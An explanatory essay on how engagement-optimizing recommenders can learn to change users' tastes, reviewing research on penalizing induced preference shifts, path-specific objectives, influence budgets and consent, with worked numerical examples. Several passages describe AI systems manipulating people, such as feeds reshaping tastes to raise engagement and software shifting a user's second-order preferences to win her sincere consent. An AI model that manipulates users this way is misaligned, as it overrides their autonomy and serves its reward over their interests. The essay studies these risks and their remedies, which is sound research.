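A law can make a company let Nora turn off her feed, but while the feed is on, the software will still pick whatever scores highest on the company's measure. If that score depends on what she likes, the software may be able to raise it by changing what she likes. Several groups of researchers have therefore tried to write limits on influence into the calculation.

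### Why it can pay to change a user

A recommender that plans only for the next video mostly has to work with the tastes Nora already has. But YouTube, Meta and others have worked on recommenders that maximize engagement over long periods. These recommenders use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns to favour those that lead to more reward over time. Such a system can increase engagement by finding better videos for Nora or by changing her tastes so that she is easier to please.

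Some tastes are worth more to a company than others, as Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The company may have more videos that suit them, strong tastes can produce more engagement than mild ones, and predictable viewers are easier to serve. Suppose Nora dislikes videos of neighbours quarrelling but would come to enjoy them. If the app shows them to her, it loses ten minutes of her viewing at first, then gains half a minute every evening, so it recovers the loss after twenty evenings. A system that planned one evening ahead would not show her these videos, but one that planned three months ahead would, even if nobody at the company intended this or knew about it.

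*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for the simple case where a system can permanently change a person's tastes. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change, because any initial loss becomes negligible when averaged over enough evenings.

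Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. A misleading headline gets a click today but reduces the reader's trust in the feed later, so a short-sighted system keeps choosing such headlines. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

The 2022 paper also tested the incentive on simulated users, whose choices became more predictable if their tastes moved into certain regions. All of them started outside those regions. A long-term recommender pulled their tastes strongly towards one area, and a short-term one did so more weakly. The long-term recommender got more engagement (7.49 against 5.71), but its selections scored far lower when judged by the users' original tastes (−0.08 against 1.99). The researchers had designed the simulated users so that changing their tastes would increase engagement. The result therefore shows that software can find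 this strategy when it exists, but not that real people's tastes work the same way.

### Evidence from real users

Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, used Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to test a related theory, that companies make it harder for people to change their tastes because settled tastes are easier to predict. Rystrøm's measure, "Barrier-to-Exit", applies to readers whose ratings show unusually high interest in a category, such as thrillers, and later unusually low interest. It adds up each reader's middling scores between those two points. A larger total is supposed to mean that the reader had to do more to show that her taste had changed.

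The barrier rose significantly over the two decades. But the analysis covers only 50,626 people out of about 15 million, and all of them changed by this measure. The data also don't include what Amazon recommended to them, so the rise may be unrelated to the recommender.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a feed can change people. The experiment, run in 2023, randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Party loyalty didn't change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the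 researchers works, suggests that political identity may take much longer to shift.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following such accounts without it. Switching off an algorithm may therefore come too late to undo its influence. The algorithm was also X's default, so most of the people whose opinions shifted had at some point chosen to avoid it.

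The software in the experiment may have favoured posts that held people's attention that day, changing their opinions only as a by-product. The experiment doesn't show that it changed opinions because doing so served its objective. If the change was a by-product, removing the incentive to change opinions wouldn't prevent it.

Some users try to stop recommendations from changing their opinions. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who do this by deliberately ignoring some recommendations. It draws on a psychological theory that people return to their earlier opinions after a temporary change, so consuming fewer recommendations should be enough to prevent drift. But the X users who switched the algorithm off showed no sign of returning to their earlier opinions within seven weeks.

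Commercial incentives also don't have to favour narrow or predictable tastes. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes Spotify research in which people who listened to more varied music were much less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. If variety keeps customers, a system rewarded for subscriptions might broaden people's tastes. Nora might enjoy that more than the quarrels, but she wouldn't have asked to have her tastes broadened either.

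### Penalizing departures from a baseline

The remedy in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper has three steps:

1. Train a model on records of what people saw and chose, so that it can predict how their tastes will change.
2. Use the model to simulate how tastes would develop with a proposed recommender, and with one that shows random items.
3. Train the recommender to choose items that would also have suited people with their original tastes, and with the tastes they would have developed from the random items.

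The recommender then maximizes

score = E(now) + a × E(start) + b × E(random)

where each E is the engagement that the selected items would produce. E(now) uses the tastes Nora has by then, E(start) the tastes she began with, and E(random) the tastes she would have had by then with a random feed. The weights a and b determine how much the other two count. If the app had turned Nora into a fan of quarrels, a quarrel clip would do well on E(now) and badly on the others.

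When all three were weighted equally, the long-term recommender's selections suited the simulated users' original tastes far better, and E(start) rose from −0.08 to 6.21. Engagement fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper calls this loss slight, but a company that sells advertising would probably disagree.

For these results, the recommender trained on the simulated users themselves. It did almost as well when trained on the model's predictions of them, which is encouraging because a company can't observe anyone's true tastes. But the model overestimated how well the recommender without the penalty would do, predicting a total of 7.17 on the three measures when the true total was 3.36. The model still ranked the two recommenders correctly, so a company could use it to choose between them, but not to conclude that either was harmless.

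The random feed is meant to approximate having no recommender. It is an odd way to represent Nora's life without the app, since she wouldn't spend her evenings watching random videos. She might read or see her friends instead, and develop quite different tastes.

### Removing the motive

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to stop software from gaining anything by changing people. They call something "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate manipulation can easily harm it. A person's tastes fit this description.

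A clip can raise Nora's future engagement because she enjoys it, because she comes to trust the app and returns more often, or because it changes her tastes. The method counts the first two effects and leaves out the third. When the software evaluates a clip, it calculates the reward as if her tastes had developed in a default way that doesn't depend on the clip. Designers can base the default on a random recommender or on a rule for how tastes usually develop, or they can assume her tastes stay the same.

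Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a software agent that earns a reward for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects the 10. The new method calculates rewards as if the person were still in the way, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way round. If the person falls in by accident, the agent uses the short way. Similarly, if a friend got Nora interested in chess, the app could respond by showing her chess videos.

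In a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, the method slowed the drift in people's tastes without making the recommendations meaningfully less accurate. It didn't stop the drift, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat.

The method is therefore safe only where unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call "stability". They suggest that political beliefs might be relatively stable, since most people can think critically when they face influences from many directions. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, because opinions shifted within weeks.

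Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether a company had used the method properly. When effects build up over several steps, experiments can't isolate the part of the reward that comes from changed tastes, so the company has to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

This approach suits Nora if she minds a system benefiting from changing her, but it helps her less if she minds ending up with tastes she didn't want, whatever the reason.

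### Which version of the user to satisfy

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues asks whose judgement a system should serve when that judgement can change. Standard reinforcement learning scores each step with a fixed rule, called a reward function. In their model, the rule depends on the person's state of mind:

reward = R_θ(situation, action, result)

Here θ covers her tastes, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change it. So the same evening can get different scores under different values of θ.

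In their example, Bob would rate being shown conspiracy theories at −100. If they converted him, he would rate seeing more of them at +100. A system that scores each step by Bob's opinion at the time loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one. Its total is positive by the third step, even though the original Bob would rate every step at −100.

The paper compares eight possible objectives, and each has a weakness:

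| Whose judgement the system serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment, as in feeds trained on long-term engagement | Making her easier to please raises the score |
| The user's at the end, as when people rate an AI assistant's finished answers | Her earlier objections don't count |
| The user's at the start | Her present tastes may get locked in |
| The judgement she would have had without the system | The system can't help her improve on that |
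| The user's at each moment, with no influence on her tastes allowed | Often the system can do nothing |
| The user's now, with no planning ahead | Clickbait |
| That of one version of her which the designer considers right | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version's, compared with inaction | One version can block everything |

Serving someone's original wishes can push him away from them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served only his original ambition would keep encouraging him, however unhappy he became.

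The last objective in the table is the paper's own proposal. A way of behaving is "unambiguously desirable" if every version of the person that the system could bring about would rate it at least as highly as inaction. If several qualify, the designer picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another.

Suppose Nora's app considers replacing some of the gossip in her feed with cooking. Compared with inaction, the present Nora rates this at +5, a Nora who has lost interest in gossip at +8, and a Nora who loves gossip at −1. The change fails because of the −1, even if the third Nora will never exist, as long as the feed could have produced her. So the more power a system has to change people, the more versions of them can veto what it does. In Bob's extreme case, one version of him never wants to see conspiracy theories and the other always does, so only inaction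 passes.

Kanwal and Tran say that this objective tends towards inaction because inaction passes by construction. Inaction does always pass, but that is only part of the explanation. The designer is left with inaction only if the versions of the user disagree, so that every alternative that would benefit one would harm another. The 2024 paper suggests that when nothing else passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. It is also unclear what inaction would mean for a feed, which could stay blank, show posts in chronological order or show random ones.

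None of the eight objectives directly represents Nora's preferences about influence. The reward functions rate situations and actions, but not changes in her state of mind. Nora could give a low rating to an evening of quarrels, but not to being turned into someone who enjoys them. The paper acknowledges this limitation and suggests letting the reward functions rate such changes too.

### A budget for influence

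Kanwal and Tran turn their idea of bounded influence into a formula that compares a person's expected tastes with the system and under a baseline:

D(t) = d(expected tastes at time t with the system, expected tastes at time t under the baseline)

D(t) ≤ δ at every time t

D(0) + D(1) + … + D(T) ≤ B

Here d is some measure of distance, δ is the most distance allowed at any one time, and B is the total budget up to the final time T.

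Suppose Nora's interests are 50% gossip, 30% cookery and 20% history, and would stay that way under the baseline. To measure distance, add up the differences for the three topics in percentage points. Let δ be 20 and B be 50:

| Week | Gossip | Cookery | History | Distance from baseline | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 55% | 28% | 17% | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 60% | 25% | 15% | 20 | 30 |
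| 3 | 60% | 25% | 15% | 20 | 50 |
| 4 | 60% | 25% | 15% | 20 | 70 |

The feed stays within the weekly cap but exceeds the total budget in week 4, even though Nora's tastes haven't changed since week 2. The budget adds up distances, so a lasting change uses more of it every week. Over a long enough period, any fixed budget would rule out even a small permanent change.

Kanwal and Tran present δ as a limit on the speed of change. In fact it limits how far Nora's tastes are from the baseline at a given moment, and two cases show the difference:

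- Her tastes drift away from the baseline by 2 points a week. In week 11 the distance reaches 22 and breaks the cap, though she has never changed quickly.
- Her tastes swing in one week from 60% gossip, 25% cookery and 15% history to 40%, 35% and 25%. Each set is 20 points from the baseline, so the swing is within the cap, though her tastes have moved 40 points in a week.

To limit the speed of influence, a designer would have to measure how much Nora's tastes change each week and subtract the change expected under the baseline. The result would be 2 points a week in the first case and 40 in the second.

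Measuring distance from a baseline has an advantage when the baseline moves. If Nora would have gradually lost interest in gossip without the feed, a feed that kept her interest at 50% would use up more of the budget every week. A speed limit on changes in her actual tastes would miss this influence.

The formula also compares expected tastes, which are averages over possible outcomes. Suppose a feed is equally likely to shift Nora's interests to 70% gossip, 20% cookery and 10% history, or to 30% gossip, 40% cookery and 30% history. The average equals her baseline, so the formula gives a distance of zero, even though either outcome would put her 40 points from her baseline. Designers could avoid this by calculating the distance for each outcome and averaging the distances.

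### Who sets the limits

Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the measure of distance and the size of both limits to designers. A company could choose a baseline in which Nora already watches a lot of gossip, or a budget too large to restrict the system. An outsider would need to know all these choices to judge whether the limits protected Nora.

The formula also doesn't measure whether Nora welcomes a change. If she wanted less gossip and the feed helped her cut it to 40%, with 35% cookery and 25% history, she would be 20 points from the baseline, the same distance as if the feed had pushed her to 60% gossip. Ashton and Franklin also made this objection to the two methods from 2022. The penalty applies even to welcome departures from the baseline, and Farquhar and colleagues' method doesn't reward the software for helping people change as they wish.

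Kanwal and Tran recognize that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path involves serious harm, such as addiction. But this is only part of the problem, because Nora's wish to watch less gossip deserves respect even if her habit is harmless.

Letting Nora choose the baseline would help. She could ask the app to help her bring gossip down to 30% by spring, and the company could measure distance from that plan. A feed that kept her at 50% would then be using up its budget. Her plan wouldn't cover changes she would welcome but hasn't thought of, such as a love of boat restoration, so she might also want to set aside a small allowance for surprises.

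Even a budget that Nora set herself would limit only how much the app influences her. A secret experiment that barely changed her tastes would stay within that budget, and she might object to the secrecy more than to the change. The app would need separate rules about which methods it may use and what it must tell her.

### Asking before the shift

Ashton and Franklin suggest that the recommender ask for consent. If it could predict how a recommendation would change a user's tastes, it could tell the user beforehand and ask whether they were comfortable with the change. This would separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, which none of the formulas can do.

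The system would first need to forecast how its recommendations would change a viewer. The predictive model from the 2022 paper could in principle do this, but it was tested only on simulated users. Most single clips have almost no effect on anyone, and even Google's trial of exploratory videos had only tiny effects, so an accurate forecast for one viewer would usually be that nothing will happen. Any real change is likely to come from hundreds of clips together, so the app would have to ask the viewer about them as a group.

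Forecasts based on viewing records also depend on assumptions about why people watch. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof that observation alone can't reveal both what people prefer and how rationally they pursue it. If Nora watches gossip until two in the morning, she may love it or may be bad at stopping, and a forecast based on the wrong explanation could be inaccurate.

If the app asked too often, Nora would probably start agreeing without reading the questions. To help prevent this, the company could use an influence budget to decide when to ask. The app might ask only if it predicted that her tastes would move more than 10 points from her plan. If she agreed to the change, the company would adjust the plan.

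Her answers might also conflict over time. In an example from the 2024 paper, Alice asks an AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore this and help her order fast food. The paper leaves open which instruction the assistant should follow. Asking for consent can't settle this by itself, because she gave both instructions. It would help if the assistant had asked at the start how she wanted cancellation to work, for example only after a day's wait.

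A more serious problem is that the system could first change Nora's second-order preferences, as Ashton and Franklin concede, and then get her sincere consent. If the company rewarded the software for every "yes", the software could gain more reward than it lost by showing her a month of videos defending gossip, just as it could with the quarrel videos.

Designers can make this less likely by not rewarding the software for consent and by treating second-order preferences as delicate too, so that the software gains nothing by changing them. Kanwal and Tran's model of a person includes long-term commitments and values as well as passing wants, so a designer could give the commitments and values a much smaller budget. These measures would have the same weaknesses as before, since removing the software's motive to change preferences doesn't prevent it from changing them as a side effect, and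 people sometimes have good reasons to change their values.

The app could also ask Nora what she wants before it has had much chance to influence her, and show her that answer whenever it asks again: "In March you said you wanted to enjoy gossip less. Is that still true?" The old answer shouldn't bind her, but if she had forgotten feeling that way, seeing it would give her a reason to wonder what had changed her mind.
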